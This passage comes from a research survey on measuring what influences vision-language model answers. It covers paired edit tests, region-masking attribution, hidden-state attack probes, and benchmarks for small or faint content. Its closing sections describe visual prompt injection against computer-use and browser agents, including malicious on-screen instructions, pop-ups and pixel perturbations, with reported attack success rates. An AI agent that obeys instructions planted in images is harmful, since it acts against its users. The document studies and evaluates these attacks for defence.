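The best evidence comes from a paired test, in which the investigator changes one part of the image, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the answers change more than they do after an unrelated edit of the same size. If nobody knows which part to suspect, masking regions and measuring the effect can narrow the search. Attention maps and detectors that read a model's internal states can also suggest where to look, but neither shows that the content changed the answer.

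### A paired test with 500 images

Suppose an investigator has 500 screenshots, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether column C is over budget. The investigator copies each screenshot, adds a pale line of text endorsing one answer to the copy, and asks the model the same question about both versions. With the line added, 30 answers switch to the endorsed answer, 10 switch away from it and 460 stay the same.

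The net shift is (30 − 10) / 500, or 4 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. It uses the formula that Balasubramanian and colleagues applied to thicker boxes:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30-10)^2}{30+10} = 10.$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.002, so if the line had no effect, an imbalance this large would occur in about 2 of every 1,000 tests. An exact version of the test, which treats the 40 changed answers as coin tosses, gives nearly the same value. The 95% interval for the net shift is about 1.5 to 6.5 points.

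The size of the shift alone isn't enough to judge the result. If 120 answers had moved toward the endorsed answer and 100 had moved away from it, the net shift would again be 4 points, but the statistic would be only 1.8 and the p-value about 0.18.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten questions about each of 50 screenshots would provide less evidence than one question about each of 500, because one odd screenshot could affect ten answers. To account for this, investigators usually resample whole screenshots instead of single questions when calculating the interval.

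A result across 500 pairs doesn't show which of the 30 answers changed because of the line. An investigator can better explain a single incident by running that one image many times with and without the suspected content. If a model gives the wrong total in 40 of 50 runs with the line and 2 of 50 without it, the line very probably caused the error.

### The control edit

Any edit to an image changes more than the image's meaning. A new line of text also adds dark pixels, covers some background and may draw the model's attention to a corner. A good control is therefore another line of the same length, colour and position, with words irrelevant to the question. The investigator then compares the model's outputs for the two lines, as Dessai did by changing only the heading on a card. SpurLens compares different photos, so it is better at finding possible cues than at proving what effect a particular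 cue had.

Removing an object requires a different control, because the software that fills the gap may alter the rest of the picture. To control for this, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* ran 500 photos through an image editor twice, once with an instruction to remove an object and once with an instruction to change nothing. The table shows how often each version changed Qwen3.5-9B's top answer.

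| When the model answered | Nothing removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before explaining | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| After reasoning | 8.0% | 13.8% |

When the model reasoned before answering, removing an object from the photo changed 13.8% of answers, and processing the photo without removing anything changed more than half as many. Without this control, an investigator would have attributed the whole 13.8% to the missing object.

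Investigators also need to check the edit. The same researchers rejected an edited photo if more than a fifth of its pixels had changed, or if less than half of the changed area belonged to the intended object. Only 36% to 41% of candidates passed all the filters. Three people then checked 60 of the remaining pairs, and in 93% of their judgments the intended object was gone. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a similar rule, requiring enough change inside the intended region and very little outside it.

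An investigator who can't edit the image can change the prompt instead. In *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked six recent models to count things in 1,586 pictures that suggested a wrong number, such as six bottles in packaging printed with "24". They then repeated each question with a short rule added, such as one telling the model to ignore numbers written in the image. The rules raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 43% to 65%, and the other models' by 12 to 22 points. As controls, they tried general advice and rules meant for a different kind of picture. These produced at most a fifth of the gain, so the improvement came mostly from the content of the rule, not from having an extra instruction.

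The wording must stay the same except for the rule being tested. In that study, changing "are there" to "are visible" shifted Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy by almost 7 points.

### How much answers vary anyway

Models can give different answers to identical requests, even at temperature 0, which is meant to make them always choose the most likely next token. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports that five identical runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 73% accuracy, with a 7-point gap between the best and worst runs. The test set had only 43 clips, so that gap amounts to three clips. *DecoyCount*, which used far more images and three repeats, put the random variation at about 1.9 points.

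Running the unedited images twice shows how many answers change without any edit. Suppose 8% do. In the example with 500 pairs, that would be 40 changed answers, the same number as in the test with the pale line, so the total alone would not show that the line had an effect. But random changes should split about evenly, with 20 in each direction, so the 30-to-10 split in the line test is evidence that the line influenced the answers.

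Two or three repeats give only a rough idea of the variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which measured how token probabilities differ between identical runs, gives an approximation for the error in an estimated standard deviation $\sigma$ after $N$ runs:

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(N-1)}}.$$

With three runs, the error is about half of $\sigma$, and with ten it is about a quarter. This matters most in tests for small changes in probability, where the variation may be as large as the effect.

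Repeating a test on the same images also can't show whether the result would hold for other images. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B's scores had a standard deviation of less than half a point across three runs on each of five tasks. The paper warns against using this figure to compare models, because the choice of test items adds much more uncertainty.

A paired test can also reveal that a model's answer stayed the same when it should have changed. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changed the correct count, for example by giving an animal an unusual number of legs. A small Qwen model answered 138 of the normal pictures correctly. After the edit, it gave the same, now wrong, answer for 131 of those 138. Accuracy on normal pictures alone would have suggested that the model was counting.

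### Searching for the region that matters

Often the investigator has a strange answer but no suspect. One approach is to divide the image into regions, mask or blur each in turn, and measure how the probability of the original answer changes. The usual measure is the drop in log-probability,

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image without the region}).$$

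If removing a region cuts the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, $\Delta$ is about 1.4. A negative $\Delta$ means the region made the answer less likely. $\Delta$ can detect an influence too weak to change the answer, which a record of whether the answer changed would miss.

These measurements produce a ranking of regions, which needs its own test. A deletion curve shows the answer's probability as the investigator removes regions in order, starting with the highest-ranked. An insertion curve starts from a blurred or blank image and restores them in the same order. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall quickly and the insertion curve rise quickly. For example, two rankings of the same four regions might give these deletion curves:

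| Regions removed | Probability, good ranking | Probability, poor ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The area under the curve summarises each ranking. With the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, the area is about 0.28 for the good ranking and 0.73 for the poor one.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, built a search method called EAGLE on these ideas. It divides the image into patches of similar colour and looks for a small set of regions, $S$, that is both sufficient and necessary for the answer. For a one-token answer, the score is

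$$F(S) = p(\text{answer} \mid S) + \big[1 - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{everything except } S)\big].$$

If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.7 when it receives only $S$, and 0.2 when it receives everything else, the score is 0.7 + (1 − 0.2) = 1.5 out of a possible 2. EAGLE starts with the best single region, then keeps adding whichever region raises the score most. Ranking all $N$ regions this way means scoring $N(N+1)/2$ sets, or 2,080 for 64 regions. This took roughly 3 to 13 minutes per image on open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters.

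When EAGLE ranked regions by their effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions, the area under the insertion curve (higher is better) was 0.70, compared with 0.56 for the better of two rival methods. The area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.46, compared with 0.51. This comparison favours EAGLE, because its search optimises almost the same quantities that the curves measure. Its individual results are easier to judge. When LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported a snowboard, EAGLE traced the error to a surfboard. InternVL3.5 failed to recognise a spoon partly hidden by a fork, but recognised it after the researchers masked the fork's head.

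*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces VSTREAM, a much faster method designed for models that reason at length. VSTREAM groups visual tokens into objects, blocks of text and other meaningful regions. During training, it blocks the language model's attention to random combinations of regions and records the drop in log-probability. It then fits a linear formula to predict that drop from the attention weights in every layer. After training, VSTREAM can estimate each region's influence while the model is still writing, without blocking anything.

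| | EAGLE | VSTREAM |
|---|---|---|
| How it removes a region | Masks it in the image | Blocks attention to its tokens, during training only |
| Access needed | Probability of a chosen answer for any masked image | Attention weights, and the ability to block attention |
| Preparation | None | About 4.5 hours on one GPU, with 2,000 examples |
| Time in use | Minutes per image | About 0.02 seconds per ten tokens of output |

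A service that returns only text doesn't give enough access for either method. An outside investigator can still run a paired test, or mask regions and count how often the answer changes over many runs.

VSTREAM's estimates are also less reliable in some of the cases where an investigator would most want them. It was trained only on examples that the model had answered correctly. When the model was going wrong, the estimates became less accurate about a fifth of the way through its reasoning. They were also less accurate on kinds of task missing from the training data.

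### Attention maps as evidence

Many tools show attention as a heatmap over the image, but the heatmap doesn't necessarily show which regions caused the answer. The VSTREAM paper compared several methods' rankings of regions with the measured effects of blocking those regions. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the average correlation was 0.40 for raw attention and 0.72 for VSTREAM. Random rankings scored 0.31, so raw attention was only slightly better than guessing. Since random rankings should score about zero, these figures are more useful for comparing methods than as absolute scores.

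VSTREAM makes its predictions from the same attention weights, so they contain useful information. But a plain heatmap averages all layers equally, including those whose attention has little effect on the answer.

Some attention maps pick out the important regions, but proving that they do requires an intervention. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports such a test on a system that had learned which regions to attend to in images with small objects. Masking the regions it attended to most cut its accuracy from 84% to 37%, while masking the same number of random regions cut it only to 78%. The random masks are a necessary control because hiding any part of an image may lower accuracy.

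Written reasoning also makes the effect of an image detail harder to measure, because a model may describe the detail early on and then base its answer on that description. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a police officer's cap. A method that traced only direct influence on the answer ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the strongest route through the written reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all the routes raised it to 2nd. An investigator who masks the image but keeps the model's original reasoning could therefore underestimate the effect of a detail that the reasoning already describes. It is safer to run the model again from the start with the masked image, so that it writes new reasoning.

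With an open model, an investigator can also copy internal states from a run on one image into a run on another, and check whether the answer changes to match the first image. This shows where in the model the difference between the images takes effect. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses mirrored photos because mirroring swaps "left" and "right" without making the question harder. The study kept only pairs where the model answered correctly for both images, so the method explains correct answers better than mistakes.

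### What masking gets wrong

Covering part of a photo with a grey rectangle also adds new content. Such images are rare in training data, and the model's answer may change because the picture looks strange or because the covered area has a recognisable shape. Blurring changes the photo less but may leave enough detail for the model to recognise what was there. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) fills the area with noise calculated from the image, to keep the result closer to a natural picture.

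An image looks less natural as more of it is masked. Once most of it is gone, that unnatural appearance may affect the output more than the order in which the regions were removed. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) therefore judges rankings of regions by the early part of the curves, where only a few regions are missing.

Blocking attention to tokens avoids the hole but may remove too little information, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches. Editing the original file removes the pale line before that mixing happens. It also tests the resizing step, which matters if the suspected content appears only in the smaller copy.

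The choice of regions can also hide an influence. If EAGLE divided the 4K desktop screenshot into 64 regions, each would cover about 360×360 pixels. The icon would fill about 3% of one region, and the pale line would probably share a region with the white background, since the method groups similar colours. A high score for that region would point to the corner of the screen but not to the line. In the EAGLE paper, increasing the number of regions from 36 to 64 improved the insertion score slightly and hardly changed the deletion score.

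Content that covers the whole image is even harder to test. A faint watermark, or the tiny pixel changes that attackers calculate, may be present in every region, so removing one region of 64 leaves 98% of it in place and may not change the answer at all. It is better to weaken such content everywhere at once, for example by compressing the image, and to apply the same treatment to a clean copy as a control.

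Searching one region at a time can also miss combinations of regions. If the same misleading number appears in two places, removing either copy may have no effect because the other remains. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that large regions mix evidence with irrelevant material, while small ones split the evidence into pieces that seem unimportant alone. One of the paper's methods tries sets of small regions and learns which regions recur in the best sets. In a test of whether models report objects correctly, a single mask found this way corrected 94% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's errors and 96% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's.

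Those rates show that a small part of the image can often decide the answer. But a search that keeps the best of many masks is likely to find one that works, even if the regions it selects have no sensible connection to the question. The investigator should therefore use the search to form a hypothesis, then test it on new images with a paired edit.

### When changing a relevant region does nothing

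A lack of response to a masked region is also hard to interpret. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested six open models by blurring the part of each image that the question was about. The visual sensitivity index measures how far the blur moved the model's probabilities for the next token:

$$\text{VSI} = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{p'(a)},$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of token $a$ with the original image and $p'(a)$ is its probability with the blurred one. Zhang counted a model as insensitive to an image if the index was below 0.05. This is a low value but not zero. If the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 80% and "no" takes up the rest, the index is about 0.04, so that case would count as insensitive.

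By this measure, 40% to 97% of samples were insensitive, depending on the model and the benchmark. In a set of 200 samples, Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to blurring the relevant region in 41.5% of cases, but to blurring the whole image in only 6%. The model was therefore using the images, but it often didn't depend on the region that seemed most relevant.

Insensitivity to blurring may be harmless, because the rest of the picture may imply the answer or the blurred object may still be recognisable. The highest rates of insensitivity came from a benchmark with many charts and diagrams, where the software that located the relevant region worked poorly. Insensitivity also wasn't a reliable sign of error. On questions about whether an object was present, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% wrong in the least sensitive fifth of samples and none wrong in the most sensitive fifth. On another benchmark the pattern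 reversed, with 15% wrong in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive.

Zhang then examined 83 samples to which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive. For each of the six models, a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output could tell blurred images from originals 72% to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but the models' top answers changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. The low figure for Qwen3-VL-8B is partly due to how Zhang chose the samples, but the other five models also rarely changed their answers.

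Finding information inside a model is therefore not evidence that the answer depends on it, as Liu and colleagues also found with art-style questions. The same caution applies to detectors that look for attacks in a model's internal states.

### Detectors that read hidden states

As a model processes an image, each layer produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a screenshot contains an attack. It could flag an attack before the model acts and, unlike ScaleGuard, would not need to reread the image at several sizes.

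The standard measure of a probe's performance is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen clean example. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hidden states to recognise screenshots with a malicious banner. The test had 20 attacks and about 200 clean screenshots, and the probe's AUC of 0.998 means it ranked the attack higher in all but about 8 of the roughly 4,000 attack-clean pairs.

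But only the attack screenshots had a banner, so they differed from the clean ones in appearance as well as intent. The researchers made three control versions of each attack screenshot, keeping the banner's position, colours and size but changing its contents. Then they tested whether the probe scored the malicious banner higher than the controls.

| Malicious banner compared with | AUC | 95% interval |
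|---|---|---|
| Clean screenshots | 0.998 | 0.991 to 1.000 |
| Banner with no text | 0.990 | 0.970 to 1.000 |
| Banner with a harmless command | 0.718 | 0.585 to 0.867 |
| Banner with scrambled text | 0.489 | 0.327 to 0.647 |

The probe could not distinguish malicious text from gibberish. It had apparently learned to recognise a banner of text in a certain style. It also separated harmless commands from clean screenshots with an AUC of 0.993, so it would probably raise many false alarms in use.

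The probe may respond somewhat to meaning, since the malicious banner scored higher than the harmless command in 18 of 20 matched pairs, though the researchers used only five different harmless commands. The scrambled text also kept the attacks' punctuation and capitals, so the probe may have relied on those. The study covered only one model and 20 test sequences, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it shows that a nearly perfect AUC can be misleading.

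Four even simpler facts about each prompt, including how much longer it was than the clean version, perfectly separated clean examples from attacks placed in a web page's underlying text. The probe, which used more than 100,000 numbers, scored only 0.705 and 0.771 on the two kinds of text attack. Telling them apart was easy by design, since every attack added words and no clean example did. A probe trained on these text attacks did no better than chance on the banners (AUC 0.512), so there was no sign that it had learned a general idea of a malicious instruction.

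Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, report better results with a broader detector. It compares an input's hidden states with stored examples of harmless and malicious inputs, and scores the input by how many of its nearest neighbours are malicious. On images given to Phi-3.5, an open model, the detector had no false alarms and an F1 score of 0.99. On Gemma 4, another open model, its F1 score was 0.68 with the original alarm threshold and 0.98 after the researchers adjusted the threshold for that model, so a threshold that works for one model may fail for another.

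The malicious test images included harmful requests and injected instructions rendered as text, while the harmless images came from collections of visual questions, so part of the detector's success could come from recognising pictures of text. An investigator could test this by running the detector on scrambled and harmless versions of the same images, like those Li and colleagues made.

A detector of this kind needs access to hidden states, which a company has for its own models and anyone has for open ones. Even a perfect detector would show only that an attack was present, because Li and colleagues' labels recorded whether a screenshot contained a malicious banner, not whether the model followed it. To find out whether the banner changed an agent's action, an investigator would still have to remove the banner and run the agent again.

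## Do capability and robustness benchmarks test small, faint and peripheral content?

Benchmarks often test whether a model can find something small, and a few also move content around the image. They mostly test faintness by degrading the whole image. None of seven benchmarks published between 2023 and 2026 measures whether a faint or peripheral detail changes the answer to a question about something else, although two come close.

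### Five tests of fine detail

*V\** (Wu and Xie, 2023) introduces V\*Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about details that a model could easily overlook in 191 photographs averaging 2246×1582 pixels. Of the questions, 115 are about an attribute of an object, such as its colour or material, and 76 are about the position of one object relative to another. People answered 99% correctly and GPT-4V answered 55% correctly, compared with 36% expected from guessing.

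*MME-RealWorld* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 29,429 questions about street signs, satellite photos, financial tables, traffic and surveillance images. The object in question could fill at most a tenth of the image. This limit is loose, since it allows an object 548 pixels square in an image of the average size, about 2000×1500 pixels. Such an object fills about 200 times as large a share of its image as the 64-pixel icon does of the 4K desktop.

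The targets are much smaller in *VER-Bench* (Qiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose 374 questions depend on clues covering an average of 0.25% of the image, or roughly 87×87 pixels. That average share is still five times the icon's share of the screen.

*VisualOverload* (Gavrikov, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses 150 paintings that are crowded with figures and mostly reproduced at about 4K resolution. About half of the 2,720 questions concern the whole scene, such as whether it is day. The others are about particular people, objects, numbers or inscriptions.

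*HRScene* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines 25 existing datasets, with images of up to 35,503×26,627 pixels. The datasets include V\*Bench and parts of MME-RealWorld, so HRScene isn't independent evidence.

| Benchmark | What is small | Does the question name it? | Best score at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench | Objects in crowded photos | Yes | 75% (Wu and Xie's own search system) |
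| MME-RealWorld | Objects filling at most 10% of the image | Usually | 59% on perception questions (Qwen2-VL-7B) |
| HRScene | Varies between datasets | Varies | 62% (Qwen2-VL-72B) |
| VER-Bench | Clues averaging 0.25% of the image | No | 77%, average of four scores (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| VisualOverload | Details of dense paintings | Yes, except in questions about the whole scene | 69.5% (o3) |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Shi and colleagues' tests with symbols are a better guide because they included GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4.

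How researchers chose the questions also affects the scores. OpenAI's o3 got only 19.6% of VisualOverload's hardest questions right, but a low score was almost guaranteed because a question counted as hard only if at most a fifth of the 37 tested models had answered it correctly.

VER-Bench's selection process probably favoured the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each question, answer and set of clues. The researchers then kept only the items on which several other models agreed, and human experts removed errors. A clue that Gemini overlooked would probably never have entered the benchmark, and the agreement filter would tend to remove clues that another model missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro also got the highest score, which may partly reflect its role in writing the questions.

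### Finding a detail and being influenced by it

One VisualOverload question asks for the colour of the leftmost ship flag. Because the question names the flag and its location, a correct answer shows that the model can see the flag when directed to it. It doesn't show whether the flag would affect the model's answer to "Is it day?" Testing that would require asking "Is it day?" about both the original painting and a copy with a different flag.

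Models can rank in opposite orders on these two abilities. Suppose a tester has 100 desktop screenshots with an icon in the corner. The tester asks two models what colour the icon is, then asks for the total of column C in each screenshot, with and without the icon.

| | Names the icon's colour correctly | Gives a different total without the icon |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
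| Model B | 60 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

A fine-detail benchmark would rank model A higher. If both models' totals are equally accurate and vary little between identical runs, model B is the better choice for spreadsheets, because irrelevant content on the screen affects it less. But a low score on fine detail doesn't show that a model ignores such detail, since a detail it can't name may still influence its answer.

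VER-Bench is closer to ordinary use because its questions don't name the clue. For example, a model might have to use a distant statue in a bay to work out where a photo was taken. But the clue is always relevant, so the benchmark can detect when a model neglects a detail but not when an irrelevant one misleads it. The prompt also asks the model to list its clues, which encourages it to search for them.

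Qiang and colleagues used those lists to score the clues separately from the answer. GPT-4o scored 63 out of 100 for its answers and 47 for covering the right clues, and every other model also scored higher on answers than on clues. Models may sometimes have answered from other evidence, or used a clue without listing it. A judge model assigned the scores by rating similarity, so the 16-point difference doesn't mean that 16% of the answers lacked evidence.

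### One size per image

Schild and de Melo note that high-resolution benchmarks generally test each image at a single resolution. When a model fails, the score doesn't show whether the question was hard or the software had shrunk the detail too far. The same model might pass at one resolution and fail at another, as with the pale line on the desktop screenshot.

HR-Bench, one of the datasets in HRScene, is a partial exception because it has an 8K and a 4K version. According to *Revisiting Multimodal KV Cache Compression* (2025), the 4K images are crops of the 8K images around the relevant objects. Cropping keeps the target's original pixels but removes much of its surroundings, so the target fills more of the picture. A difference between scores on the two versions therefore can't isolate the effect of resolution.

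In HRScene, Zhang and colleagues tested the same images at different sizes, but only with one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and two datasets. The model did best at 1,840 pixels on driving photos and at 3,628 pixels on HR-Bench. A benchmark that fixes one image size may therefore favour models that work well at that size.

They also found that GPT-4o scored higher than Qwen2-VL-72B on aerial photos of about 1K resolution (74% to 70%) but lower on telescope images of about 20K (69% to 81%). They attribute the reversal to Qwen's ability to take images at their original size. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in subject.

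### Moving and shrinking the target

HRScene includes a more controlled test of position. It places an ordinary photo in one cell of a blank white grid, asks a question about the photo, and repeats this for the other cells. In a 10×10 grid, the photo covers 1% of the canvas. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four models.

| Model | Photo alone | Average over the 10×10 grid | Best cell minus average |
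|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84.1 | 84.6 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.9 | 79.9 | 10.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6 | 44.8 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.7 | 32.9 | 33.7 |

Adding blank space didn't lower Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy but halved GPT-4o-mini's. The last column exaggerates the effect of position, because the best of 100 cells will beat the average partly by luck. The paper reports an average of 63.9% and a gap of 39.9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but these figures can't both be right because the best cell would then exceed 100%.

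Another HRScene test fills the other cells with similar pictures and asks for the row and column of the picture that matches a caption. Across 18 models, accuracy was lowest when the matching picture was a moderate distance from the top left corner. This test is more like a crowded screen, but a model can fail it by miscounting rows after finding the right picture.

In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced V²R-Bench, with 428,000 generated images that differ in the target's position, size, rotation or background. They asked 21 models from 2023 and 2024 to name an object from 90 categories or give the direction of an arrow. In a closer study of LLaVA, accuracy fell as the target shrank and was lowest when the target filled about 1% of the image.

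Seven open models did better when the target was away from the centre. Llama-3.2-11B, for example, got 36% of arrows right in the outer area and 27% in the middle. Schild and de Melo found the opposite, a small advantage for central content. The difference may come from the tasks, since this study moved a single object or arrow, while Schild and de Melo moved a whole picture on a white canvas. On object naming, five of the seven models scored below 3% everywhere, which is too close to guessing for a useful comparison of positions.

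The benchmark's main measure of consistency is

$$C = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_v (M_v - \overline{M})^2},$$

where $M_v$ is the model's score on variation $v$, $\overline{M}$ is its average score and $N$ is the number of variations. A model that scores 2% everywhere has perfect consistency, with $C = 1$. One that scores 90% in half the positions and 70% in the other half has $C = 0.9$. The published robustness figures combine this measure with the similarity of the model's outputs and a judge model's rating, but they have the same weakness. When the object moved, Phi-3-Vision named it correctly 1.5% of the time and still got a robustness score of 96.8 out of 100.

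V²R-Bench comes close to testing unwanted influence when it changes the background and keeps the target. Fan and colleagues found that models' answers varied with the background, but the backgrounds are large and easy to see. In another task, they replaced some letters in fluent text with wrong ones and blurred them to different degrees. Models tended to report the word that the context suggested instead of the letters in the image. This task tests whether context overrides a small, blurry detail, but not whether such a detail can alter an unrelated answer.

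### Degrading the whole image

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests 49 kinds of image change, 42 of them at three strengths and seven at one, for a total of 133 settings. The changes include raising or lowering contrast, blurring, resampling, covering parts of the image, and adding text, a watermark or a border. The main comparison covers nine open models, with up to 30 billion parameters, on two sets of questions.

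How bad a change looks to a person poorly predicted how much it lowered accuracy. On MMBench, a benchmark whose questions mostly require looking at the picture, strong darkening lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 points, while a mild "glass blur", which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1. The most harmful changes resampled or warped the image and lowered some models' accuracy by up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suspect that these changes disturb the within-patch patterns that the encoder learned in training.

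Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1. The researchers kept the questions and answers the same, so some of the drop may come from correct responses being marked wrong. Inverting colours can change the right answer to a question about a car's colour, and turning a picture upside down can change which object is higher.

The added text and watermarks are the closest match to content that someone might hide in an image. Neither is among the six most harmful settings the paper lists for each collection. But a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether answers moved toward the meaning of the added text, and Lee and colleagues found, by comparing random words with false labels, that this meaning can matter a great deal.

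The choice of questions also limits what such a test can detect. Removing the images lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a collection of expert questions. Saxena and colleagues call this difference the visual gain and use it to put losses on a common scale:

$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{\text{drop in accuracy}}{\text{visual gain}} \times 100\%.$$

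By this measure, a 5-point drop is about 11% of the benefit of having the image on MMBench and 42% on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B, which gained only 7 points from the images in MMMU-Pro, scored slightly higher on average when those images were damaged. A model can therefore look robust because it barely uses the images.

### Answers that survive blurring

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* measures how often this happens across twelve benchmarks, including V\*Bench, HR-Bench and MMBench. The researchers blurred each image in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects had disappeared. They counted an answer as surviving only if it stayed the same at every step. If a model guessed independently between two options at each step, an answer would survive less than 1% of the time.

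In a second test, grey squares covered a quarter, half and then three quarters of each image. The table shows the results for three open models.

| Model | Answers that survived all blurring | Answers that survived all masking | Accuracy of answers that survived masking | Accuracy with no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32% | 48% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29% | 53% | 77% | 38% |
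| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 48% | 65% | 58% | 34% |

So a large share of answers didn't depend on the fine detail in the picture, and many of them still earned credit. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer at every level of blur was that some cows were eating hay, when the correct answer was grains. As the blur increased, its explanation shifted from details supposedly visible in the picture to what cows usually eat.

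However, neither test removes only the detail that determines the answer. Blurring affects the whole image, and the grey squares may miss the relevant object. An answer can stay the same because enough evidence remains, or because it is the model's default. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur, while 93.3% of the unchanged answers were correct. A model that answers "no" whenever it can't detect the object would produce much the same result, because its correct answers about absent objects would never change.

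The study's edited pictures test the decisive detail better, because each edit changes the correct count. A small Qwen model usually gave the same answer before and after the edit. The researchers also trained probes to read the count from the model's internal states. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar but wrong number, a probe at at least one middle layer gave the correct number a probability above 50%. For the larger Qwen model, the share was 62.5%. So in many of these failures, information about the edit had reached the language model but didn't determine the answer.

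### An audit of 253 benchmark papers

Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026), in *From Images to Tasks*, compared what benchmarks test with what people ask. They used models to extract 1,173 tasks from 253 benchmark papers and label the skills that each requires, keeping 866 tasks after exclusions. They labelled 42,617 Microsoft Copilot conversations with uploaded images in a similar way. For each pair of skills, they calculated a supply-to-demand ratio:

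$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of benchmark tasks that need both skills}}{\text{share of conversations that need both skills}}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the combination is more common in benchmarks than in use. The table lists five of the ten most common combinations.

| Skills | Share of benchmark tasks | Share of conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition and reasoning | 25.2% | 8.1% | 3.12 |
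| Reading text and recognition | 4.6% | 2.3% | 2.00 |
| Data analysis and recognition | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.39 |
| Knowledge and writing | 1.8% | 8.4% | 0.22 |
| Writing code and recognition | 0.3% | 3.9% | 0.09 |

Benchmarks consist mostly of questions with short, fixed answers and seldom require a document or working program based on an image. This matters for incidental content because an irrelevant detail can affect a long report or program in more places than it can affect a multiple-choice answer.

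But the audit sorts tasks by skill, not by how easy the relevant content is to see, so reading a headline and reading a 12-pixel footnote both count as reading text. The usage data have the same limitation, because Ye and colleagues worked from summaries of at most 50 words and had no access to the images. The conversations date from August and September 2024 and cover only images that people uploaded, not the screenshots that computer-use agents take. No one has measured how many benchmark tasks depend on small, faint or peripheral content, or how that compares with real use.

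## Do security and safety evaluations test faint, small and hidden content?

Security and safety evaluations only partly test faint, small and hidden content. Some research tests vary the size, contrast or position of text in an image, but usually one property at a time. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers have tested most visual attacks at a single image size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for prompt injection but none specifically for instructions inside images. Attaching a blank image changed some models' refusal rates by tens of points, which is a separate problem for refusal scores.

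### Public tests of visual prompt injection

*VPI-Bench* (2025) contains 306 test cases on five platforms. In each, an agent doing an ordinary task comes across a web page that displays malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against computer-use agents and up to 100% against browser agents, and existing defences gave limited protection. The headline results don't separate small or faint instructions from large, clear ones.

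The results also date from 2025. Chen and colleagues describe *VPI-Bench* as one of the closest predecessors of their test, because it gives the agent a real task and counts only a specific harmful outcome. But they found that attacks of this kind didn't reliably make leading models from 2026 leak private data or call a tool. Older styles of written instruction succeeded at most 18% of the time against commercial models, and pixel changes calculated on other models never succeeded. A new model may therefore do well on an old benchmark because the attacks are out of date.

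Many earlier tests also made the attacker's job easier than it would be in practice. Some gave the model no competing user request, and others counted a single word or a change of tone as a success. Pop-up attacks worked on commercial models, but their only goal was to make an agent click on a particular element.

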